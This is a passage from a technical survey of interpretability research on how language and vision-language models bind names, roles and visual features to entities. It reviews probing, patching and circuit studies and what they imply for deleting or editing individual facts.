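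The grid did transfer to another task without translation vectors. With Tulu-2-13B, a projection trained on different names and attributes identified which of two people a gender belonged to in 95 per cent of texts that fitted occupational stereotypes and 94 per cent of texts that contradicted them. Dai and colleagues estimated from a published chart that propositional probes had scored about 93 and 83 per cent respectively. On real documents from the Re-DocRED collection, the indices were easier to recover when a document resembled the training examples.

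Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their main texts are synthetic, and human writing may not fit the scheme as neatly. They found attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose removal sharply reduced accuracy, but they did not trace the circuit that computes the indices or determines which entities receive one. They also did not test how the grid interacts with other ways of finding an answer, which a deletion would have to block too.

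### Names attached to roles

Some relations link people in chains, where the same person is the attribute of one fact and the entity of the next. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied such chains in 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. One text was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and another was "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", kept the rest of the first text's activations fixed, and asked about Eve.

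If the vector at "Eve" had contained "has mother Daisy", the model would have named Daisy as her mother. It named Alice. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still had Beth's name in it. Qin and colleagues concluded that the vector combines a name with a role in the whole family, roughly as a sum:

vector at a name = vector for the name + vector for the role

In most of the 14 settings, adding and subtracting the difference between two roles swapped two people. This separates people from the structure they belong to, but it doesn't separate one of a person's facts from another, because someone who moves to Beth's role gets both Beth's mother and Beth's daughter.

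The links themselves are more independent. Qin and colleagues took the activations for Carol from a text in which Alice's mother was Beth and put them into the text in which Alice's daughter was Beth. When asked about Alice and Carol, the models generally answered according to the link between Alice and Beth in the receiving text. The models had therefore mostly stored the two links separately and combined them to answer, although in some of the family-tree settings the later activations also contained some information about the earlier link.

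In a final experiment, Qin and colleagues changed one direction of a fact without the other. They found a small set of attention keys and values that lead from a name to a role, and a different set that lead from a role back to a name. They replaced the values that lead back to "Alice" with values for "Daisy". The model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. So a fact that seems deleted when tested in one direction could still be recalled in the other. The edit changes the name attached to a role, so it would presumably change every answer that should be "Alice", not just one fact about her.

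### Two characters on one token

The grid gives each attribute one place. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a token can also hold information about a second entity, so Alice's height can be read from the words that describe Bob. They used a *multi-slot probe*, designed for cases where a network might represent the same trait differently at different tokens.

The probe has several linear classifiers, called *slots*, and each learns its own directions for all the traits. For each character in the list, a *routing layer* looks at the activation and decides how much weight to give each slot:

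slot weights for character e = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

prediction for character e = softmax(Σₖ weightₖ · Wₖᵀh)

Here *h* is the activation at one token, *Rₑ* is the routing matrix for character *e*, and *Wₖ* is the classifier for slot *k*. The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The training data labels each character's trait, but nothing specifies which slot the probe should use or what a slot should represent.

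Bogdan and Lindsey trained the probe on 10,000 lists of eight characters. Each character had one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience, and a four-sentence description that implied it. The activations came from the full stops, at layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64. At every full stop, the probe had to predict the trait of every character introduced so far. Its accuracy was 30 per cent with one slot, 47 per cent with two, 54 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. These averages are low because the traits of characters further back were mostly hard to recover, except for the first character's.

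The slots specialised by themselves. The routing layers used one slot, the *current-entity slot*, for the character the sentence was describing and another, the *prior-entity slot*, for the character before. The weights of the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" have nearly unrelated directions. The pattern of similarities between traits also differed between the slots (correlation 0.34), so the prior-entity slot isn't just a rotated version of the current-entity slot.

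This near-independence is useful for editing, because a vector that changes Bob's own trait should barely disturb the copy of Alice's trait on the same token. It also makes the copy easy to miss, because a probe trained to detect the current character's bravery will not detect bravery in the prior-entity slot.

Both slots also appeared in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. In these conversations, Qwen3-32B also had a slot for earlier characters described by the same speaker. The other slots differed between model families.

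### Which questions use the copy

Bogdan and Lindsey compared changes at a character's own tokens with changes to the copy on the next character's tokens:

| Question | Changing the character's own tokens | Changing the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
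| What is the tall character's name? | Changes the answer | No effect |

For the first question, patching the attention keys at the next character's tokens had more effect than patching the values. This is consistent with the model searching for the token marked "the previous character is Alice" and then reading the name there. For the question about opposites, steering the copy worked at the input to the MLP layers but not in the keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the two traits while it processes Bob, before it reaches the question. The unclear result in the table comes from steering Alice's own trait. This made "yes" more likely whether the vector should have created a conflict or prevented one, probably because it degraded the model's processing in general.

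The copy also had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to blindsight, in which people react to things they say they cannot see, but they warn about anthropomorphism.

### Two bindings on one token

If a model can't use the copy to identify who has which trait, it should have trouble with sentences that require it to record two facts at one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." "Food" comes after both people and both verbs, so it is the first place where the model can record either fact in full. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", without reasoning in writing first. Guessing between the two objects would be right 50 per cent of the time. A model that recorded only one of the two facts at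 each object and guessed the rest would reach 75 per cent, so only scores well above that show success.

Two controls stated the same facts. The *separated* version gave each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The *flipped* version put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model could record one fact at each name.

In the April 2026 results, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the main version. Much larger open models often failed too, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Bogdan and Lindsey report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were recent at the time, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect on the separated version and did substantially better on the flipped version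 than on the main one.

The controls show that the models correctly interpreted the facts and the questions. They don't entirely rule out a problem with grammar, because "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is a rarer construction than either control, and a model might fail at parsing it rather than at binding. Patching could help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment measured only the models' answers.

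We also don't know how the successful models keep entities and relations apart. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities, each of which would call for a different deletion. If the model has a single vector for "Alice prepares", an experimenter could subtract it from the activation at "food". If it puts "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another, they would need to edit the right slot. If it records one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop, changing one token might be enough.

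### Copies that survive a removal

Suppose an experimenter erases "tall" at Alice's tokens, in layers after the model has copied it to Bob's. The model may well output "no" when asked whether anyone is tall. A probe for the prior-entity slot could still decode Alice's height from Bob's tokens, and the model could still use that information to answer whether neighbouring characters are opposites.

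High probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to edit. When a text said "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* detected the removal more accurately at the box's number than at "jar", although only the tag at "jar" affected the answer. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, patching some middle-layer tokens changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A deletion may therefore have failed even if a probe finds nothing afterward.

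A model's scores can also contain information that its top answer doesn't show. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is correct and at −2 when it isn't. The model answers A every time, but B's score shows whether B is correct. Similarly, if Alice's country had been deleted, France could rank second or third and its score could still carry information about where she lived. Checking for this means comparing the scores of all the candidate countries with their scores after a text that never said where she lived.

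## How do language models represent who did what to whom?

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but the dog and the cat swap *semantic roles*, the parts that entities play in an event. The *agent* performs the action and the *patient* undergoes it. These sentences are called reversible because either animal could plausibly chase the other. A model therefore can't identify the agent from general knowledge about dogs and cats.

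In both sentences the agent comes first, so a model could get the roles right from order of mention alone. That would fail on passive sentences such as "The cat was chased by the dog", where the dog is still the agent but comes second. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) gives an example with four sentences, in which a doctor treats a lawyer or the lawyer treats the doctor, each in the active and the passive. Each sentence gets a score from a probe's output, log(P(doctor)/P(lawyer)), which is positive when the doctor is the more likely agent. The scores were 8.75 and 8.37 when the doctor was the agent, and −1.00 and −2.38 when the doctor was the patient. Changing the doctor's place in the sentence moved the score by 1.4 at most, while changing the doctor's role moved it by more than 9. The scores also favour the doctor overall, so the paper measures binding by the difference between scores.

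### Sentences with reversed roles

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to predict words is enough to make it represent roles. They used four models that had not been further trained on human feedback: BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). BERT learns by filling in missing words and reads in both directions, while the others read only left to right.

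They started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and wrote four variants of each:

| Variant | Roles | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive |
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Active |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Passive |

For each sentence, they took the vector at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They rescaled the hidden units (the individual numbers in the vector) so that a few very active ones couldn't dominate the comparison, then computed the cosine between each variant's vector and the original's.

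In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which describes the opposite event, than to its own passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer". The 117 people who rated the similarity of such pairs instead judged the passive version to be closer, and about as similar to the original as a version with synonyms.

The cosine combines every difference between two vectors, so this experiment shows that grammar affects the vectors more than roles do. A small set of units could still encode the roles. Denning and colleagues looked for such a set in a second experiment, with 1,200 sentences about giving. These used 12 grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man", and each structure had a version with the man and woman reversed. They varied the structures to prevent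 shortcuts such as combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by".

They trained linear classifiers to judge whether the same person was the giver in two sentences, using the difference between the sentences' vectors. They trained each classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible test pairs. They also trained classifiers on the attention weights between the main words, but only in BERT, because the other models can't attend to later words.

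| Source of the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Hidden units, most layers | Below 60% |
| Hidden units, best layer (GPT-2, layer 5) | 59–67% (confidence interval) |
| People's similarity ratings | 70% |
| Attention weights, best head (BERT, layer 11, head 5) | 79% |

In GPT-2's best layer, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which two structures were held out, so it had not learned a general rule. Accuracy varied much less in the best attention head, where it was 78 per cent even for the pairs whose grammar differed most. In this head, the verb and the object attended more to the giver than to the recipient in both active and passive sentences.

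The comparison with people is loose, because the 70 per cent is the share of participants who rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. Nobody asked them who the giver was, and they would surely have done better on that question.

### Roles in hidden units

Denning and colleagues conclude that models' attention heads can extract roles, but that roles only weakly influence hidden units. However, a head computes its attention weights from the hidden units at each word. If the head in BERT attends to the giver across many structures, the vectors at those words must contain something that distinguishes the giver from the recipient. The classifiers for hidden units used a single token that stood for the whole sentence. The role information is probably mostly at the words for the participants and the verb, and little of it reaches that token in a form a linear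 classifier can use.

Zhang and McCoy had more success with linear probes on the full stop, which identified the subject and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" with high accuracy in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. But every sentence was in the active voice, so a probe could identify the agent from which noun came first.

Their patching experiment is better evidence about roles, because the model had to turn an active sentence into a passive one. After "the linguist will see the student", it had to complete "the student will be seen by the". Patches that changed the subject worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. The hidden units therefore carry the agent's identity in a form that the model uses.

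Individual neurons for a role are harder to find. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia text and picked out neurons whose activity distinguished one role from the others. They disabled one role's neurons, trained the model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?", and measured the change in that role's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The columns give the models' sizes, excluding embeddings.

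| Neurons disabled | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Disabling the "agent" neurons made the two smaller models worse at identifying agents and the two larger ones better. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models have redundant or interfering representations. They saw the same trend in GPT-2 and Pythia models over five runs each, although the figures in the table come from single runs. The models were trained after losing the neurons, which gave them a chance to compensate, so the experiment shows whether a model needs these neurons to learn the task, not whether it was using them before.

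The neurons also affected more than one role. In the largest model, disabling the time neurons lowered the score for time but raised the overall score by 1 point.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Researchers began matching attention heads to grammatical relations in 2019, mostly in BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that particular heads among the model's 144 identified the direct objects of verbs or the objects of prepositions with over 75 per cent accuracy, but that no single head did well at many relations. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, and warned that attention weights may not reveal much of the grammatical information such models encode.

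Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) came closer to studying semantic roles in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They used 473 short sentences in which linguists had marked the participants in an event or state, such as a buyer and a seller. Two of BERT's attention heads tended to link the participants to the word that described the event, for example "he" to "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". The evidence was limited because the strongest attention weights on these links averaged only about 0.2 out of 1. They also found that disabling certain heads improved BERT's performance on some language tasks, by up to 3.2 percentage points.

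### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) went beyond attention patterns in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or the word after it, and record that the name has occurred before and where.
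2. At the last token, *S-inhibition heads* pick up this record and change the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. This position signal resembles the pointers that later studies found in larger models.

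To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed information about which name was repeated but kept what the sentences had in common. The model kept 87 per cent of its usual preference for "Mary", measured by the difference between the two names' scores. But when they disabled all the name mover heads, which normally supply the answer, the preference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, which they call *backup name movers*, began copying the name instead.

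The circuit finds the recipient by outputting the name that isn't repeated, without representing who gives and who receives. Wang and colleagues exploited this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice before the model predicted the recipient. GPT-2 then ranked "John", the giver, above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John. The roles were the same in both versions, so a mechanism based on roles should have been much less affected.

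*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that some of the circuit's heads in GPT-2 medium carry out a general procedure for copying an item from a list of options, which the model also uses to answer questions about coloured objects. Disabling those heads to remove a fact about Mary could therefore damage an unrelated ability.

### Circuits for particular roles

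In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) looked for circuits for eight roles, including instrument, location, time and beneficiary, but not agent or patient. They compared prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". The next word should be a destination like "office" in the first and an instrument like "truck" in the second. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the right word, and kept the 200 strongest as the circuit.

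In Pythia-1B, 20 components accounted for about 90 per cent of the estimated contribution for each role. This is only modest concentration, because the finished circuits had just 31 to 36 components. Circuits for different roles shared relatively few components, which is a more useful result for selective editing. Disabling the instrument circuit might therefore leave the model's handling of locations mostly intact, but low overlap is only indirect evidence of this, since even a few shared components could matter a lot.

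Aljaafari and colleagues also measured how well the model performed with only a circuit's connections active. During training, this performance rose and fell sharply, while the circuits' structure changed gradually. The beneficiary circuit never met the study's threshold for being indispensable.

The task also doesn't require the model to store information about an event. "Truck" isn't in the prompt, so the model only has to predict a plausible instrument after "with the". A circuit for this could be quite different from one that records which of two people chased the other.

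### Redirecting a head's attention

Denning and colleagues did not disable or patch the BERT head that tracked givers, so its attention pattern doesn't show that it affects the model's output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) did intervene on four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had found attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model beginnings such as "The woman by the window is" and forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "window". If these heads determine which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should then prefer to continue with "dusty" rather than "amused".

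They measured this with a score called subject preference. Let *p* be the probability of "amused" when the choice is only between "amused" and "dusty". Then

σ = (p(full sentence) − p("The window is")) / (p("The woman is") − p("The window is"))

A score of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means it treats the window as the subject. The average over 46 sentences was 0.94 before the intervention and 0.72 after it. The model still favoured the true subject, so it must have got the information from elsewhere.

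Redirecting four random heads served as a control. On the score above, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12 per cent of resampled comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads matter more than random ones. On a measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words, this happened in only 3.5 per cent. The subject heads probably contribute something, but much less than their attention patterns suggest. GPT-2 small is an old and very small model, and such heads may matter more or less in larger ones.

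Other interventions also show that heads with a clear pattern can have little effect. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) uses saliency, an estimate of how much each connection matters to the prediction, to distinguish *gather heads* in early layers from *aggregate heads* in middle layers. Switching off the aggregate heads lowered the probability of the correct word significantly more than switching off random heads did, but switching off the gather heads did not.

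Backup heads are one possible reason. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) learned an adjustable gate for every attention head in several Llama 3 models, then used the gates to classify each head as helping with a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. Several small sets of heads were each sufficient for the same task, and each head's role depended on which other heads were active. Disabling a head can therefore change what the remaining heads do, as it did with the backup name movers.

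### Disabling heads to remove one fact

Suppose a text says that the dog chased the cat and that the cat then chased a mouse. An attention head that links verbs to their agents would do so for both events, because it applies the same weights throughout the text. Disabling the head therefore wouldn't remove just one of these facts. It would impair the model's representation of who did what in every sentence if the model depended on the head, and it might change very little if the model had backups.

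Choosing heads by relation would probably not solve this. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines heads involved in contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in its context. Most of the effect of intervening came from heads that mattered across relations, and less came from heads specific to one relation or a family of related ones. The contributions were roughly additive, so the more specific heads could in principle be targeted separately, but this would still affect every fact with the same relation.

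An experimenter could be more selective by disabling the head at only one word, such as the first "chased". Timkey and Linzen made this kind of intervention, changing attention only from the verb, and the model still favoured the true subject. As with facts in a list, the activations at the words that describe the first chase look like a better target, because they belong only to that event.

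## Do image and vision-language models bind features to objects?

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere, so it raises the same binding problem as a text about two people and two countries. A language model has a vector for every word, so it can mark which words belong together. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, turns a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another. These vectors are called *embeddings*. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. CLIP's score for how well a caption fits an image is the cosine between their embeddings.

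If an embedding simply added up the features in a picture, the two pictures would come out identical:

v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere) = v(blue) + v(cube) + v(red) + v(sphere)

Ordinary training does little to prevent binding errors. The wrong captions usually mention different things, so a model can reject them without encoding which colour goes with which shape.

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often treats its inputs as unordered sets of concepts. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh ran a similar test in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). For each image, CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the features swapped, so guessing would score 50 per cent. CLIP was right 56 per cent of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured solids, and 50 to 51 per cent of the time on two sets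 of photorealistic scenes with animals.

### Binding within each embedding

CLIP's embeddings can contain information about which colour goes with which shape even when CLIP fails to match captions to images. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes to read the colour of a given shape from a single image or caption embedding. On new CLEVR scenes, the probes were right 96 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for captions.

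A probe that detected only which two colours were present could get half the answers right, so random guessing among eight colours, which would score 12 per cent, is too low a baseline. For a stricter comparison, the researchers trained encoders to recognise features without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text. The evidence that CLIP binds features to objects is therefore stronger for images than for captions.

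A single linear map applied to the caption embeddings, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, improved CLIP's image-caption matching on several collections of real images. Much of the binding information was evidently already in the embeddings, but in forms that could not be matched using cosine similarity alone.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined what form it takes. They found that the embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object:

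f(red cube, blue sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

One study approximated CLIP's embedding of a scene as a sum of vectors, one for each object. It estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contained the object, separately for each position. These sums explained 84 per cent of the variance in the embeddings of animal images and 92 per cent for captions. Sums of separate vectors for each feature explained 71 per cent for images and 84 per cent for captions. Most of the embedding is therefore a bag of features, and a smaller part is specific to how the features are combined.

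Uselis and colleagues then subtracted each part and trained new probes on what remained of the image embeddings:

| Vectors subtracted | Features recognised | Whole objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| The scene's features | 5% | 85% |
| The scene's objects | 2% | 1% |
| Randomly chosen objects | 86% | 92% |

The second row shows that a feature can still be recoverable after an attempt to delete it. A probe for "red" fails, but a probe for "red cube" still succeeds. The third row is less informative. Subtracting every object's average removes most of what a linear probe can use, but it had the same effect on an untrained encoder with random weights. The subtraction also removed both objects at once, so it doesn't show that one could be removed alone.

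### Why the two encoders don't match

Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a list of objects to an embedding the *binding function*. CLIP has one for images and one for captions, and the two must agree for images to match their captions. If both followed a simple rule for combining a colour with a shape, they could agree even on combinations absent from training. If each encoder instead learned its combinations case by case, the two might agree on familiar objects but not on new ones.

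They measured the complexity of a binding function by how hard it is for another network to learn:

1. Choose between 10 and 90 per cent of the possible objects.
2. Train a small network to predict CLIP's embeddings of scenes made from those objects, given only a list of their features.
3. Have it predict the embeddings of scenes made entirely from the other objects.
4. Apply probes trained on real embeddings to see which features and objects they find in the predictions.

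A narrow network should be able to learn a simple function from few examples. For CLIP, the predicted embeddings usually contained the right features, and accuracy exceeded 80 per cent once the network had trained on more than 30 per cent of the objects. But even the best networks got whole objects right only 17 per cent of the time for images and 21 per cent for captions. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

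This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers judged complexity by the learners they tried, and they did not test whether simplifying CLIP's binding function would make its captions match.

Uselis and colleagues showed that separate encoders for scenes and queries can learn to bind features to objects. They trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on lists of features, with one encoding scenes and the other queries. With 400 possible objects, training on about half was enough for the models to recognise unseen ones reliably. With 125,000, recognition rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage, the share of possible objects included in training, increased from 30 to 40 per cent. Uselis and colleagues emphasise coverage, but their training also included wrong answers made by swapping features, which are rare in CLIP's ordinary training.

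Small networks could predict the embeddings of these successful models. The best simple formula added a product to the sum of features:

embedding ≈ Σ u(feature) + Π v(feature, object's position)

The product resembles Smolensky's bindings, except that it multiplies the features of both objects together. No term belongs to the red cube alone, so changing the cube's colour changes the product for the whole scene. A formula with a separate product for each object would be easier to edit, and it also captured binding, though less well.

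### Indices for objects in an image

Many later systems divide an image into patches, compute a vector for each patch instead of one for the whole image, and feed these vectors to a language model alongside the words. Such a model could tag patches with binding IDs, as language models tag names and countries. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, report that an object's patches and the words that refer to it share a binding ID.

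Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, traced how seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families complete a description. The image might show a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, with the prompt "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". In Qwen2-VL, three groups of attention heads produce "green triangle":

1. In layers 12 to 16, heads at the words for each object retrieve an index of its place in the image, called a *position ID*.
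2. In layers 18 and 19, heads at the last token select the position ID of the object that the prompt hasn't mentioned.
3. In layers 20 to 27, other heads use this ID to find the object's patches and copy its features.

To test these roles, the researchers used photorealistic images of two coloured animals. They subtracted a head's average output for one animal's position and added its average for the other's. This made all seven models name the other animal's colour in more than 79 per cent of cases, for each of the three groups of heads. These are the best results from a search over the strength of the change and the number of heads.

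The position IDs also appear in the attention keys of each object's patches. In an earlier version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) swapped two objects' IDs in the keys of Qwen2-VL's later layers. When they asked for one object's colour, the model gave the other's in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

This closely resembles what happens in text. The IDs are independent of an object's features, they combine by addition, and the model finds an index before the content, as in a lookback. The index may partly reflect order of mention. With two animals, the one on the left is also first in reading order, and in a test on ordinary photographs, the researchers identified the IDs by the order in which the model listed the objects. In the Qwen models, the IDs followed an object's position relative to the other objects more than its absolute position in the image.

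### Errors when objects look alike

The models made many more mistakes when the objects shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues found weaker position IDs in those images, so they patched in average IDs from successful trials with distinct objects. The table shows how often each model described the missing object correctly.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, IDs patched in |
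|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

The patch recovered half the lost accuracy in one model and less than a third in the others. Since the patched ID indicates where the right object is, many of the remaining errors probably arise later, when the model retrieves the features. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

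### Lines and labels

Drawing lines and symbols on an image can help a model bind features to objects. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) divided images into four rows with horizontal lines, put a symbol (&, #, $ or @) beside each row, and used the same symbols in the prompt. They propose that each object's patches then acquire a *Grounding ID*, which ties the object to its row's symbol.

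They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with one object per row. They copied the activations at two objects' patches from one image into another, placing each object's activations in the row with the other's symbol. They left the activations at the symbols unchanged. For example, if a green square's activations came from row @ and were placed beside &, the model still answered "green square" when asked what was in row @. Its answers followed the original symbol in 98 per cent of cases and the new symbol in 2 per cent.

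In a second test, the receiving image had four new symbols, none of them &. Before the swap, the model could correctly answer that nothing was in row &. After the swap, it named the object that had come from row & in 86 per cent of such cases. The patches must therefore carry information specific to the symbol, not just a row number.

This makes a Grounding ID different from the content-independent tags in text. Hasani and colleagues compare it to the lexical mechanism, which finds a fact by the name in the question. Erasing the symbol at its own patches could therefore leave a usable copy on the object.

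The cues also made descriptions more accurate. With 20 objects in an image, the share of listed objects that were really there rose from 14 to 65 per cent. Cues in the prompt alone gave 29 per cent, and cues in the image alone gave 39. The cues improved accuracy on other tasks too:

| Task | Model | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.7% | 53.0% |
| Counting | GPT-4o | 10.5% | 32.3% |
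| Visual search | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Visual search | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 80.6% |

It is harder to know how much of this comes from Grounding IDs, because the prompt for describing scenes also included an instruction to scan the image row by row. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, however, the cues lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, partly because the model missed objects that crossed the grid lines.

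### Changing one object's feature

Uselis and colleagues came closest to testing whether an edit to one object leaves another intact. To turn the red cube in a scene green, they replaced its vector:

f′ = f(scene) − u(red cube) + u(green cube)

They then found the real scene whose embedding was closest to the result. The edit counted as correct only if that scene contained both the new object and the unchanged one. They also checked whether probes found the right contents. The table separates scenes whose two objects shared no features from those whose objects shared a colour or shape. DINOv2 is a model trained only on images.

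| Embedding | Closest scene correct: nothing shared | Closest scene correct: feature shared | Probes correct: nothing shared | Probes correct: feature shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 99% | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| CLIP, CLEVR images | 100% | 38% | 98% | 77% |
| Larger CLIP, CLEVR images | 98% | 10% | 98% | 80% |
| DINOv2, CLEVR images | 89% | 30% | 97% | 95% |

The edit is almost perfect when the objects share no features and much less reliable when they do. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference between overlapping vectors, the same problem as crosstalk in a tensor product. For example, if an embedding records "red" only a little more strongly for two red objects than for one, subtracting a red cube would also remove most of a red sphere's redness. Weaker edits often worked better in scenes with shared features, which fits this explanation. But the scores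 are for the whole scene, so they don't show whether a failed edit damaged the other object or failed to change the intended one.

The experiments on models that read image patches leave the question open. Assouel and colleagues patched in new features for one object but measured only the answer about that object. Hasani and colleagues moved two of the four objects in each image and recorded the answers only for those two, so we don't know whether the model still described the other two correctly.

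## What does the relation contribute when a model recalls a stored fact?

When a model completes "The mother tongue of Marie Curie is" with "Polish", the answer comes from its weights, because the text never mentions Polish. The model needs both the name and the relation to recall it, since Marie Curie is also associated with "physics", "radium" and "Paris", and the relation alone would allow any language.

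### Three steps from name to answer

Most later research on this process starts from an account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, based on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For the Curie prompt, the steps would be:

1. Early MLP layers add many of Curie's attributes to the vector at the last token of her name.
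2. Attention carries information about "mother tongue" to the last token of the prompt, "is".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" read from the name and extract "Polish".

Geva and colleagues tested the first step by converting the vector at a name's last token into a score for every word in the vocabulary. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. Cancelling the output of ten early MLP layers at the name's last token cut this share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

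For the second step, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking the name lowered it by up to 60 per cent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the name did. This order held whether the relation came before or after the name, though when it comes before, as in "The mother tongue of Marie Curie is", the name's tokens can already attend to it.

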